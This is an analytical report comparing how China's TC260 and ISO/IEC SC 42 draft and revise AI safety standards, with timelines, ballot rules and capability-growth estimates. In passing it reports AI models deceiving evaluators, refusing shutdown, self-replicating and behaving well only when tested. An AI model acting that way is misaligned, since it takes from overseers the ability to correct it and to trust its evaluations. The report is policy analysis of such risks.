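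If nobody asks for a change, a standard stays as it is until its periodic review, called the systematic review under the old rules. SC 42's 2022 standard on AI terminology was due for one in 2027, and the committee planned for its experts to start examining the text 18 months earlier. From May 2027, every document will instead have a stability date, and users can expect it to stay the same until then.

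For a first edition, that date can be at most five years away. Before it arrives, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A confirmation can set the next date up to 12 years ahead, and the committee can confirm a document as often as it likes. It may bring the date forward, but no rule requires it to when AI systems improve. Twelve years may be reasonable for a vocabulary but would be far too long for a catastrophic-risk line, so keeping the line current would depend on a member asking for an earlier change and winning enough support.

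### Consensus and the power to delay

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important affected group. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

An objection counts as sustained opposition only if it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants and comes from an opponent that represents an important part of the interests concerned. The opponent must also state the objection at minuted meetings and maintain it. The committee's leadership judges this case by case. The Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the leadership finds sustained opposition, it must try in good faith to resolve it, but it doesn't have to succeed.

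This gives the chair a lot of influence. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but decides when a committee draft is ready for the enquiry stage. If there is doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting can settle it. At the enquiry and approval stages, only the votes matter, and nobody can claim sustained opposition.

A large enough minority can block a draft in those votes. Suppose 32 national bodies vote on a DIS, all of them participating members of SC 42. Nine votes against would block it, because nine is more than a quarter of 32, even though the other 23 make up more than two-thirds. If many countries from outside SC 42 also voted in favour, the opponents would need more than nine votes to exceed a quarter, and the two-thirds test could become the harder one for the draft to pass.

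A much smaller group, just two participating members, can slow a draft down. When the secretariat proposes to revise a committee draft or send it to the enquiry stage, any two of them can force a discussion at a meeting by disagreeing within eight weeks. If the meeting fails to reach agreement, the committee has up to 12 weeks to distribute another draft, which goes out for at least eight weeks of comments. One round can take 28 weeks, plus the wait for the meeting. Two members can also force a meeting over the chair's decision after an enquiry vote. They can't hold a text back indefinitely if most of the others want it, but half a year is a long delay for a line about current AI systems.

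The 36-month limit may help opponents block a new standard through delay, without winning a vote. If they keep the project from reaching the enquiry stage by month 30, the central office will cancel it unless the committee gets an extension. Supporters may also drop a disputed threshold to get the rest of the document agreed in time. Without its threshold, a line would no longer oblige anybody to act at a particular point.

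A participating member that loses can appeal, first to JTC 1, then to the technical management board and finally to the council above it. An appeal against a decision on a proposal or draft must raise a question of principle or show that the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so an appeal is more likely to delay publication than drafting. The board takes up the case at its next meeting. If the dispute reaches the council, it has 12 weeks to decide.

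## How long each process takes when measured the same way

TC260 needed 141 days for its generative AI text and SC 42 planned 27 months for its guidance, but the two counts start at different stages of the work. When every text is dated at the same points, the gap is much smaller, and for some kinds of Chinese standard it disappears.

### Four dates for every text

A TC260 project starts when SAC issues the project plan, and an SC 42 project starts when SC 42 registers a proposal that its members have approved. The first public draft is the earliest text that people outside the drafting group can comment on. For TC260 this is the draft it puts online, and for SC 42 the nearest equivalent is the committee draft. Publication is the date the final text is released, and entry into force is the date it takes effect.

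SC 42's texts have no effective date of their own, and TC260's guides and technical documents need no transition period. These also need no project plan from SAC, so TC260 can work on one for months before anyone outside knows about it.

A dash in the table means no reliable date is available, and "by" means the text had reached that stage on or before the date given. SAC/TC28/SC42, the Chinese mirror of SC 42, wrote the two texts marked "mirror committee".

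| Text | Project start | First public draft | Publication | Entry into force | Draft to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003, generative AI (technical document) | – | 11 Oct 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | No transition required | 141 days |
| TC260-005, AI ethics (guide) | – | 17 Apr 2026 | 19 May 2026 | No transition required | 32 days |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI | Call for drafters, Mar 2024 | 23 May 2024 | 25 Apr 2025 | 1 Nov 2025 | 337 days |
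| GB/T 45652, training data | – | 3 Apr 2024 | 25 Apr 2025 | 1 Nov 2025 | 387 days |
| GB/T 46347, AI risk management (mirror committee) | 2023 | – | 5 Oct 2025 | – | – |
| GB/Z on grading AI devices, Part 1 (mirror committee) | 2025 | – | 30 Apr 2026 | – | – |
| GB on AI agents | 27 Jun 2026 | – | Project cycle ends Dec 2027 | Usually a year after publication | – |
| GB on human-like AI services | – | – | Approval expected Apr 2027 | Usually a year after publication | – |
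| ISO/IEC TS 25568, generative AI risk | 12 Feb 2025 | By 8 May 2026 | Planned for 20 Jan 2027 | None of its own | 257 days if on time |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1, generative AI terms | By 8 Apr 2024 | By Nov 2025 | Listed for 17 Mar 2027 | None of its own | – |
| ISO/IEC TS 22443, AI ethics | By 8 Apr 2024 | – | Unpublished in June 2026 | None of its own | – |

### Where the time goes in China

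SESEC reports that TC260 officially released TC260-003 on 4 March 2024 and called for drafters of its successor, GB/T 45654, the same day. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, TC260 took comments on a public draft from 23 May to 22 July, and the standard came out on 25 April 2025. Preparing the draft therefore took 80 days, the comment period lasted 60 days, and revising, reviewing and approving the text took 277 days.

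The 277 days are two-thirds of the total, and the Measures set no minimum length for any step in that period. Cutting the comment period to the two weeks that TC260 often allows for a practice guide would have brought the standard out only about a month and a half sooner.

The standard on training data, GB/T 45652, took longer still. A separate Digital Policy Alert timeline, also titled *China*, puts its comment period at 3 April to 2 June 2024, fifty days ahead of the other draft's. Both standards came out on the same day. SAC may well have approved them together, in which case the training data standard was delayed until the other was ready.

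Both also had a 190-day transition. But GB/T 45654 did not appear on TC260's website until 30 June 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), so companies that relied on the site had 124 days to prepare for the final text. They could already follow the rules in TC260-003 from February 2024, twenty months before the national standard took effect. This early guidance is TC260's main benefit from issuing a technical document first.

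The fastest text in the table is TC260-005, a guide to the ethical use of AI. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) gives 17 April as the date of the draft and 26 April as the deadline for comments. The draft may have appeared slightly earlier, since LexisNexis describes the release only as recent. TC260 published the final guide 23 days after the deadline. The nine-day comment period was shorter than the two weeks TC260 gave for its guides on industrial data and data erasure, so two weeks isn't a minimum. But companies had little reason to object to this guide, because it creates no new rules and collects existing law and common industry practice, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). A text that set a new limit on what developers may release would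 probably attract more objections.

Mandatory standards are much slower. Working Group 9 discussed the CAC's proposal for a standard on AI agents at the start of April 2026, and SAC approved the project on 27 June, less than three months later. *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), SAC's notice of 29 mandatory projects, gives the drafters 18 months, longer than for any other project on the list. It allows 8 months for electric wheelchairs and 16 for heated tobacco products.

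Most of the other projects revise an existing standard, whereas the agent standard is new and its drafters still have to agree on a definition of an agent. If they use the full 18 months and SAC sets the usual one-year transition, the standard will bind companies from about the end of 2028, two and a half years after the project started. AI agents may be quite different by then.

The standard on human-like AI services is on a similar course. The CAC published a draft regulation on these services in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. The plan was to develop the standard alongside the regulation, but SESEC reports that the drafters must now revise it significantly to match the final rules. Working in parallel can save time only if the regulation doesn't change much. With the usual transition, the standard would take effect about two years after the regulation came out.

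### Where the time goes in SC 42

SC 42 first met in April 2018, which sets only an upper limit on how long its established standards took to write. It published its AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022 and its management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), has a publication date of 6 February 2023. It spent at most four years and ten months in SC 42, and probably less, because the committee didn't start all its projects at its first meeting.

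The current projects are more informative, including the amendment that will add generative AI to the vocabulary. China listed it as an approved project in a proposal to SC 42 dated 8 April 2024. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the European catalogue entry for the amendment, lists 17 November 2025 as the close of the enquiry vote and 17 March 2027 as the publication date. The European edition may come out a little later than the international one, but the amendment will probably still have taken close to three years, and it only defines terms. Members would have far more to disagree about if they were setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

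Ethics guidance allows a rough comparison between the two bodies. SC 42's TS 22443, on societal concerns and ethical considerations, was an approved project by April 2024 and had only just reached the approval stage on ISO's June 2026 list, so it had already taken more than 26 months. Only 32 days of TC260's work on its own ethics guide are publicly visible, and it must have spent some time writing the guide before then. But to have taken as long as SC 42, it would have had to start by early 2024, and a guide that mostly collects existing rules should not need two years.

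### Two texts on generative AI risk

The closest comparison is between SC 42's TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI, and the Chinese national standard that Alibaba Cloud's drafters proposed based on its framework. The proposal comes from SC 42's Chinese mirror committee, so its timeline reflects the ordinary Chinese procedure for national standards, without TC260 or CAC sponsorship.

China proposed the international text on 8 April 2024 in SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which requested a technical specification on the 24-month track and included an outline. SC 42's members voted on the proposal from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, according to the ballot form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*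 (2024). The German standards institute's project record, DIN's *Information technology*, gives the start date as 12 February 2025. The ten months between China's proposal and that date don't count toward the 24 months.

The project was due to circulate a committee draft on 20 August 2025 and publish on 20 January 2027. SESEC still listed it at its initial stage at the end of December 2025, and members had the committee draft by 8 May 2026, so the draft was between four and nearly nine months late. Members were still considering it on ISO's June 2026 list.

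If SC 42 keeps to January 2027, it will have taken 257 days from committee draft to publication, 80 fewer than TC260 and SAC needed for GB/T 45654. But those 257 days must cover comments on the draft, another vote of at least eight weeks, editing, and any second draft the comments require. The original plan allowed 17 months for the same work, which would move publication from January to October 2027 if counted from May 2026. October seems more realistic. The specification would then have taken 32 months from the start of the project and three and a half years from China's proposal.

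The Chinese national text is much further behind. It was last known to be a proposal, which the mirror committee's working group on trustworthy AI discussed between 24 and 26 December 2025. SESEC reports that the drafters wanted to align the national schedule with the international one, while some experts wanted to publish first, hoping for an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage.

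Publishing first may be difficult. SAC's *国家标准委关于下达2026年第五批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), issued in May, covers plans for 299 recommended standards, and new texts in that batch typically have a project cycle of 15 months. If SAC had approved the generative AI project in January 2026, straight after the meeting, the standard would be ready in April 2027 on that cycle. That is later than SC 42's official date but about six months ahead of the more realistic one. If SAC approved it in October 2026, it would be ready in January 2028 and would probably come out after the international text.

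The drafters could finish early, because the cycle is a deadline and the Measures allow a much faster pace. They could also ask for a guiding technical document (GB/Z) instead of a full standard. On the ordinary schedule, however, the Chinese procedure is not much faster than SC 42's for this subject.

### What Chinese texts take from SC 42

Any Chinese lead on generative AI risk would come partly from SC 42's work. By December 2025, SC 42's experts had been discussing the international draft for most of a year, and the Chinese drafters could reuse its framework rather than work out for themselves which risks, stages and organisations to cover. China has contributed a good deal to that framework, since it proposed and leads the project. The other countries' experts mainly add a review that the national text would not otherwise have had.

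But the drafters would change the content too much for the national standard to count as even a modified adoption of the international one. In SAC's May 2026 batch, modified adoptions of ISO and IEC texts have a cycle of 12 months instead of the usual 15, which suggests that SAC expects a finished international text to save about three months. A project that borrows only a framework would save less time and would presumably get the full 15 months.

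GB/T 46347, a standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, shows that such borrowing may save little time. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), it has three main sources: SC 42's ISO/IEC 23894, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, and a Chinese standard identical to ISO's general standard on risk management. The drafters took the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894 but added six areas of capability and a scoring system that rates organisations from "initial" to "optimization", so the standard, like the generative AI proposal, is not an adoption.

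It was also slow, taking between 21 and 33 months, about as long as SC 42 is likely to need for TS 25568. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) gives its project number as 20231740, in which the first four digits are the year of the plan, and SAC published the standard on 5 October 2025. The SC 42 text may have saved the Chinese drafters some effort, but their standard still came out 32 months after the SC 42 text.

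The mirror committee relies on SC 42 in other ways too. By July 2025 its group for international work had adopted two SC 42 standards, one on terminology and one on management systems. A planned national standard on how well companies use AI grew out of an industry association's text that refers to ISO/IEC 42001. In each case, the Chinese drafters could use basic concepts that SC 42's members had spent years agreeing on.

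TC260's fastest work shows much less sign of this. The only other document required to apply GB/T 45654 is a Chinese standard on information security terms. GB/T 45654's requirements support China's filing system for generative AI services and follow Chinese categories of illegal content, for which SC 42 has no equivalent. SC 42's work therefore does little to explain how TC260 finished the earlier version in 141 days.

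### State direction or document type

China's speed could come from the CAC, which can prioritize a text, or from TC260's power to issue documents that need fewer steps. The dated cases allow a rough test because they include different types of document from the same sponsor and documents of the same type from different sponsors.

TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 come from the same committee, cover the same subject and serve the same regulator. TC260-003, a technical document, took 141 days from public draft to publication. GB/T 45654, a national standard, took 337 days, even though its drafters began with a finished text. A six-month transition period followed. The standard on AI agents has an 18-month cycle even though the CAC formally proposed it. The CAC's backing does not seem to be enough to speed up a slow type of document.

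Document type also affects how long the work takes when the CAC is not the sponsor. On 30 April 2026, SAC approved the first part of the mirror committee's series on grading AI devices (*关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). It is a GB/Z, or guiding technical document, and took at most 16 months, since its project number dates from 2025. GB/T 46347, a full standard from the same committee, took at least 21 months. In July 2025, three more guiding documents, on AI models for industry, were scheduled to take nine months, and SESEC expected drafting to take much less time than for a national standard.

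Documents of the same type still move at different speeds depending on their priority. GB/T 45654 came out less than 14 months after the call for drafters, much faster than GB/T 46347. Providers need GB/T 45654 to file their services with the authorities, while GB/T 46347 is voluntary and so far supports only pilot assessments. Practice guides vary even more. TC260 finished the ethics guide 23 days after comments closed but took eleven months for its guide on academic platforms.

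With so few cases, it's hard to say how many months a regulator's interest saves, because the cases also differ in other ways. GB/T 45654 had TC260-003 to build on. Its count also begins with a call for drafters instead of a project plan, which partly explains the difference from GB/T 46347. The ethics guide may have been quick because it was easy to agree on.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, first issued a set of security requirements for AI systems and later developed them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI can approve a technical specification within its own committees, but a European Standard also needs the approval of national standards organisations. ETSI said this approval gives the standard a broader international scope and more authority, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*. TC260 did much the same with generative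 AI, issuing a technical document and then a national standard. No agency directs ETSI as the CAC directs much of TC260's AI work, so a committee can evidently publish a light document first without state direction. TelecomTV gives no date for ETSI's earlier requirements, so we can't tell how much time this saved.

SC 42 also has lighter documents, such as technical specifications, that need fewer votes, but they have not made it fast. The official plan for one technical specification, TS 25568, runs to 23 months from the start of the project, and another, TS 22443, has already taken longer than that. Most of the delay to TS 25568 so far came before the committee draft, when no ballot was under way. Cutting votes can't save much time if the experts take a year or more to agree on a text to vote on.

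Document type explains most of the difference within TC260, but not the whole gap with SC 42. The CAC's influence probably matters most in combination with document type. Companies had reason to take TC260-003 seriously because the authorities would judge their filings by it. SC 42 also has a quick option, the Publicly Available Specification. But the committee's members have less reason to hurry, because few companies would have to act on one and no regulator is waiting for it.

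## What each body has written about catastrophic risk, and how often it has revised it

TC260 deals with weapons misuse and loss of control mainly in guidance, which it has updated every September since 2024. The numbers in its standard for companies that file generative AI services apply only to content. SC 42's published standards leave each organisation to decide which AI risks are acceptable. None of these texts sets a catastrophic-risk line, meaning a stated level of dangerous capability that triggers a duty.

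### The numbers in GB/T 45654

China's national standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654, has two main thresholds. A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of the sampled content a model generates must also contain none of the 31 risks listed in the standard's Appendix A. In CSET's translation, these risks fall into five groups.

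| Group | Risks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion of the state, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
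| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, and content too unreliable to help the user |

The limit on training data uses only the first four groups, or 29 risks.

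None of the 31 risks is a catastrophic risk as such. The nearest are promotion of terrorism, harm to national security and harm to another person's physical health. An assessor could probably count instructions for making a nerve agent under one of these headings. But they would count as one bad output, the same as an insult about someone's home region, and a model tested on 1,000 outputs could produce 100 bad ones and still pass.

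A separate rule requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that clearly invite illegal content. To test this, the standard suggests a bank of at least 500 questions covering the first two groups in the table. A provider could include weapons questions under terrorism, but the description of the bank doesn't call for any.

Both thresholds also apply only to content, either in the training data or in the model's output. If a model copied itself to another computer, or behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, its output might contain nothing on the list.

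These numbers have hardly changed. The October 2023 draft listed 31 risks and set a 5 percent limit on data sources, and the national standard published in April 2025 kept both. TC260 had two chances to revise them, in the final technical document and in the standard, while AI models improved a great deal. Leaving a number unchanged matters less for a content threshold than it would for a catastrophic-risk line.

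The test material changes much faster than the thresholds. Under the standard's reference methods, providers should update their list of banned keywords at least once a week and their test questions at least once a month. They also need a procedure for repeating their in-house safety assessment after an important model update. Providers do all of this without any action by TC260, so the tests can keep up even if the standard stays the same for years.

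Monthly updates would also suit tests for dangerous capabilities, but the provider compiles its own question bank. A company that wants to launch a product has little reason to look for questions its model would fail, and with a catastrophic risk, one missing question could matter a great deal.

### A warning missing from the national standard

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, told providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of AI and to be careful with systems that might be able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also mentioned the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

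This was an early official warning, but it didn't set a catastrophic-risk line. TC260 didn't define deception or self-replication, suggest a test for either, or tell providers what to do if a model showed signs of them. A company could comply by "paying attention", which an assessor can hardly check.

The national standard GB/T 45654 is based on TC260-003, but the warning appears in neither its requirements nor its list of risks. The standard does call for providers to inspect models for backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden triggers. Backdoors are a more ordinary security problem than a model that deceives people of its own accord.

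The new standard has more authority than the earlier text but contains less about catastrophic risk. TC260 may have dropped the passage because the new standard had a narrower purpose. According to its introduction, it mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A general call for vigilance is hard to test, so it fits badly in such a standard. TC260 could also cover the subject in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it had first published in September 2024.

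### The AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and 2025

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists risks and matches them with technical and administrative responses. Version 2.0 followed a year later. In their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version covers catastrophic risks in more depth.

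| | Version 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Version 2.0, 15 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Control over weapons knowledge could be lost, and extremists and terrorists might obtain it through AI systems |
| Main response | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training; trace how customers use AI systems | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
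| Loss of control | A future risk that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control | First item in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI |
| Main response | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human control at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Grading | Grade AI systems and register those above "a certain threshold" | Five levels of risk |

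TC260 revised its description of the weapons risk more than it revised the countermeasures. Version 2.0 covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it answers a question. Sheehan and Singer quote one of the countermeasures, excluding sensitive data from training, which was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words. This measure does little about retrieval, because a system can look up a document that it wasn't trained on.

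The response to loss of control changed more. Version 1.0 listed it last of three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The table at the end of that version gave only one technical measure for it, emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety. Those controls would not cover a model that escaped from a developer's own laboratory. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 address the risk more directly, though the operator still has to judge what counts as "extreme situations".

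Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer cite, considered this one of the most important updates. In his view, version 2.0 brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer see it as a useful sign of official thinking. But they point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

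Neither version is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which classes the framework as a TC260 technical document. TC260 could therefore issue it without following the national-standard procedure.

The registration clause in version 1.0 comes closest to a measurable trigger. It would apply to AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had passed a threshold, and developers would have to show that they could protect those systems throughout their life cycle. The clause names a capability and a consequence, but TC260 gave no number, unit or test for the threshold, and because the clause was only guidance, nobody was obliged to register.

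Version 2.0 replaced the vague threshold with a more detailed scheme. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the scheme grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, on five levels from low to extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer describe it as still relatively high-level and expect each sector's regulators to fill in the details. Until they do, two companies could reasonably assign the same system different levels.

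### Version 3.0 and the yearly cycle

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's National Cybersecurity Week. It prepared the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The bodies TC260 brought together to draft it included the CAC's own data and technology centre.

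The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more urgent than anything in version 1.0. In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as a future risk. It now sees AI beginning to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves. It urges vigilance because the technology may develop faster than people can predict or control, or in a direction they did not choose. TC260 also describes a sharp increase in the automation and scale of cyberattacks.

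The largest changes concern AI agents. Version 3.0 treats the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots, as separate subjects, and has an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the appendix to personnel management. Under the appendix, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person must approve high-risk operations, and the operator cancels an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. The commentary also reports that TC260 discusses real cases of models that deceived evaluators or refused to shut down. In February 2024, the committee described deception only as something AI might become capable of.

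These are practical rules for an organisation that runs agents, and an auditor could check most of them. But they don't depend on how dangerous the agent is, so a developer could follow them all with a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

Version 3.0 is still guidance. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. That gives companies some reason to follow it, as they do the *Basic Safety Requirements*. But unlike those requirements, the framework isn't tied to the filing of a service. Even a precise capability threshold in it wouldn't bind anyone until a regulator or a binding standard adopted it.

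The three versions came out 371 and 364 days apart, each during Cybersecurity Week. Wen calls this pace "small, quick steps". He says the move from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks came at the end of 2025, so by his account the framework caught up after about nine months. With a fixed yearly release, the committee can't forget the subject, but the schedule suits the event more than the technology. A danger that appeared in October could wait eleven months for the next version.

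The authorities can act between versions. In May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC and two ministries issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Under the policy, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The mandatory standard on agents, now being drafted, may eventually make some of the policy testable.

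### The draft standard on grading AI applications

TC260 has also started to turn the five risk levels into a national standard. It called for drafters ten days after releasing version 2.0 and published a draft on 15 July 2026. The draft covers how to classify and grade AI applications, and would leave the grading to developers and operators.

According to China Briefing, a business information service, the method has two steps. The developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), its task (such as generating content or controlling equipment) and its capability and autonomy. It then grades each risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. The levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major, and the whole application takes the highest level that applies. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information,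 the physical world and human cognition, as well as ethical risks.

This brings TC260 closer to a catastrophic-risk line than GB/T 45654 does, because capability and severity both affect the grade. China Briefing expects that regulators may later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels. If they did, an "extraordinarily major" grade could trigger those duties. For now, the grade has no consequences of its own, and a standard of this type is normally only recommended.

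The method also suits everyday risks better than catastrophic ones, for two reasons. First, it grades by likelihood as well as severity, which works well when there are past accidents to count. No such record exists for an AI-assisted pandemic, so a company could call one very unlikely and arrive at a moderate grade. Second, the draft grades applications, so a developer that trains a dangerous model and only publishes it for download may have no particular setting or task to classify.

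The consultation deadline was almost certainly 13 September 2026, because the usual comment period for a national standard is 60 days and this one opened on 15 July 2026. China Briefing gives the year as 2027 and takes the 14 months as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of comments. If the 2026 date is right, the consultation closed the day before TC260 released version 3.0, and the drafters will have to decide whether to revise a scheme based on version 2.0.

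### Severe risk in SC 42's texts

SC 42's two main standards on AI risk work differently from the Chinese texts. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance that adapts ISO's general risk management process to AI, and it sets no limits. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, decides which need treatment and keeps the results under review. The annexes list objectives such as safety, security and fairness, and sources of risk such as a system's level of automation.

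ISO/IEC 42001, published later in 2023, does contain requirements. To be certified, an organisation must assess both the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals, groups and society. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a developer has identified weapons misuse as a risk, an auditor can check that the developer has a procedure for assessing it, but can't fail the developer for accepting a level of risk that other experts would consider reckless.

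This makes both standards usable in a hospital, a bank or an AI laboratory. It also keeps them from becoming outdated quickly, because a process for reviewing risks still applies when a new model comes out. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42001 to adopt a strict line of its own and revise it every month. But another developer could adopt no line at all and still be certified, so the standard can't serve as a common line.

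SC 42 doesn't appear to have issued a revised edition of either text. Under the old rules, the periodic review of ISO/IEC 23894 would have been due in 2028, five years after publication. TC260 produced three versions of its framework in two years, though none needed an international vote.

TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI that is still at the committee stage, is the text most likely to cover catastrophic risk. China wrote the 2024 proposal, which briefly mentions weapons knowledge, the same year that TC260 published version 1.0 with its own passage on weapons. The mention may therefore reflect Chinese concerns more than agreement within SC 42.

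The other members have since had time to strengthen, weaken or remove the passage. SC 42 has not yet published a first edition of TS 25568, so its members are still negotiating a text that China outlined in April 2024, before TC260 had published any version of its framework.

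## Whether either process can keep a catastrophic-risk line current

TC260 could probably keep the tests behind a catastrophic-risk line up to date if it put them in a practice guide and had good evidence about new models. SC 42 could write a line that stays meaningful for years, but somebody else would have to run and update the tests. Neither body could revise a binding test score as fast as AI models have improved since 2024.

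### How fast measured capabilities grow

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task in a test suite takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

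The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's table gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR is cautious about its measurements on long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 could lie between 170 and 729 minutes, and the suite has few tasks left that the latest models fail. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The previous suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 days for the current one.

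The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar measurement for cyberattack skills but requires an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend. It also recalculated METR's software results at 80 percent reliability and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

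Four months is therefore a reasonable middle figure, though it comes from a small number of models and covers only software and cyber tasks.

OpenAI's risk levels suggest a similar pace. The company first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). That interval depends on where OpenAI drew its levels and how cautiously it applied them, so it doesn't give a growth rate.

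### The revision lag in numbers

During a lag, capability grows by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). If capability doubles every four months, an eleven-month lag contains 2.75 doublings, and capability grows about sevenfold. The table applies this formula to intervals from the dated cases.

| Time | Case | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if it takes 4 months | Growth if it takes 196 days |
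|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 months | TC260-003, public draft to publication | 3 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 11 months | GB/T 45654, public draft to publication | 14 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 17 months | GB/T 45654, public draft to entry into force | 60 times | 20 times | 6 times |
| 30 months | Mandatory standard on AI agents, project start to likely entry into force | 1,200 times | 180 times | 25 times |
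| 36 months | SC 42's normal limit for reaching the approval stage | 5,000 times | 500 times | 50 times |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference over the shortest interval but a hundredfold difference over the longest. The bottom rows are too uncertain to use as forecasts. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon grew 500-fold, it would reach about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and METR has no tasks anywhere near that long.

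A model that can work on tasks seven times as long isn't seven times as dangerous, and it may be no more dangerous in a field where the obstacle is something else, such as access to a laboratory. A committee also can't use the growth rates to predict when a model will cross a particular line. AISI warns that its results do not show how these skills would work against defended, real-world systems.

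The more slowly a committee changes its rules, the lower it has to set the capability level that triggers them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and that capability doubles every four months. A committee that needs 11 months to change a rule would have to set the trigger at about 6 hours to be safe in the meantime. With a lag of 17 months, the trigger would be about 2 hours. With 36 months, it would be less than 5 minutes, which is close to METR's time horizon for the early GPT-4. A trigger that low would cover nearly every model on the market, and companies would soon treat it as a formality.

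These intervals also understate the lag, because most of them are measured from the public draft. Before that, somebody has to notice that models have changed, persuade a committee to act, and write the text.

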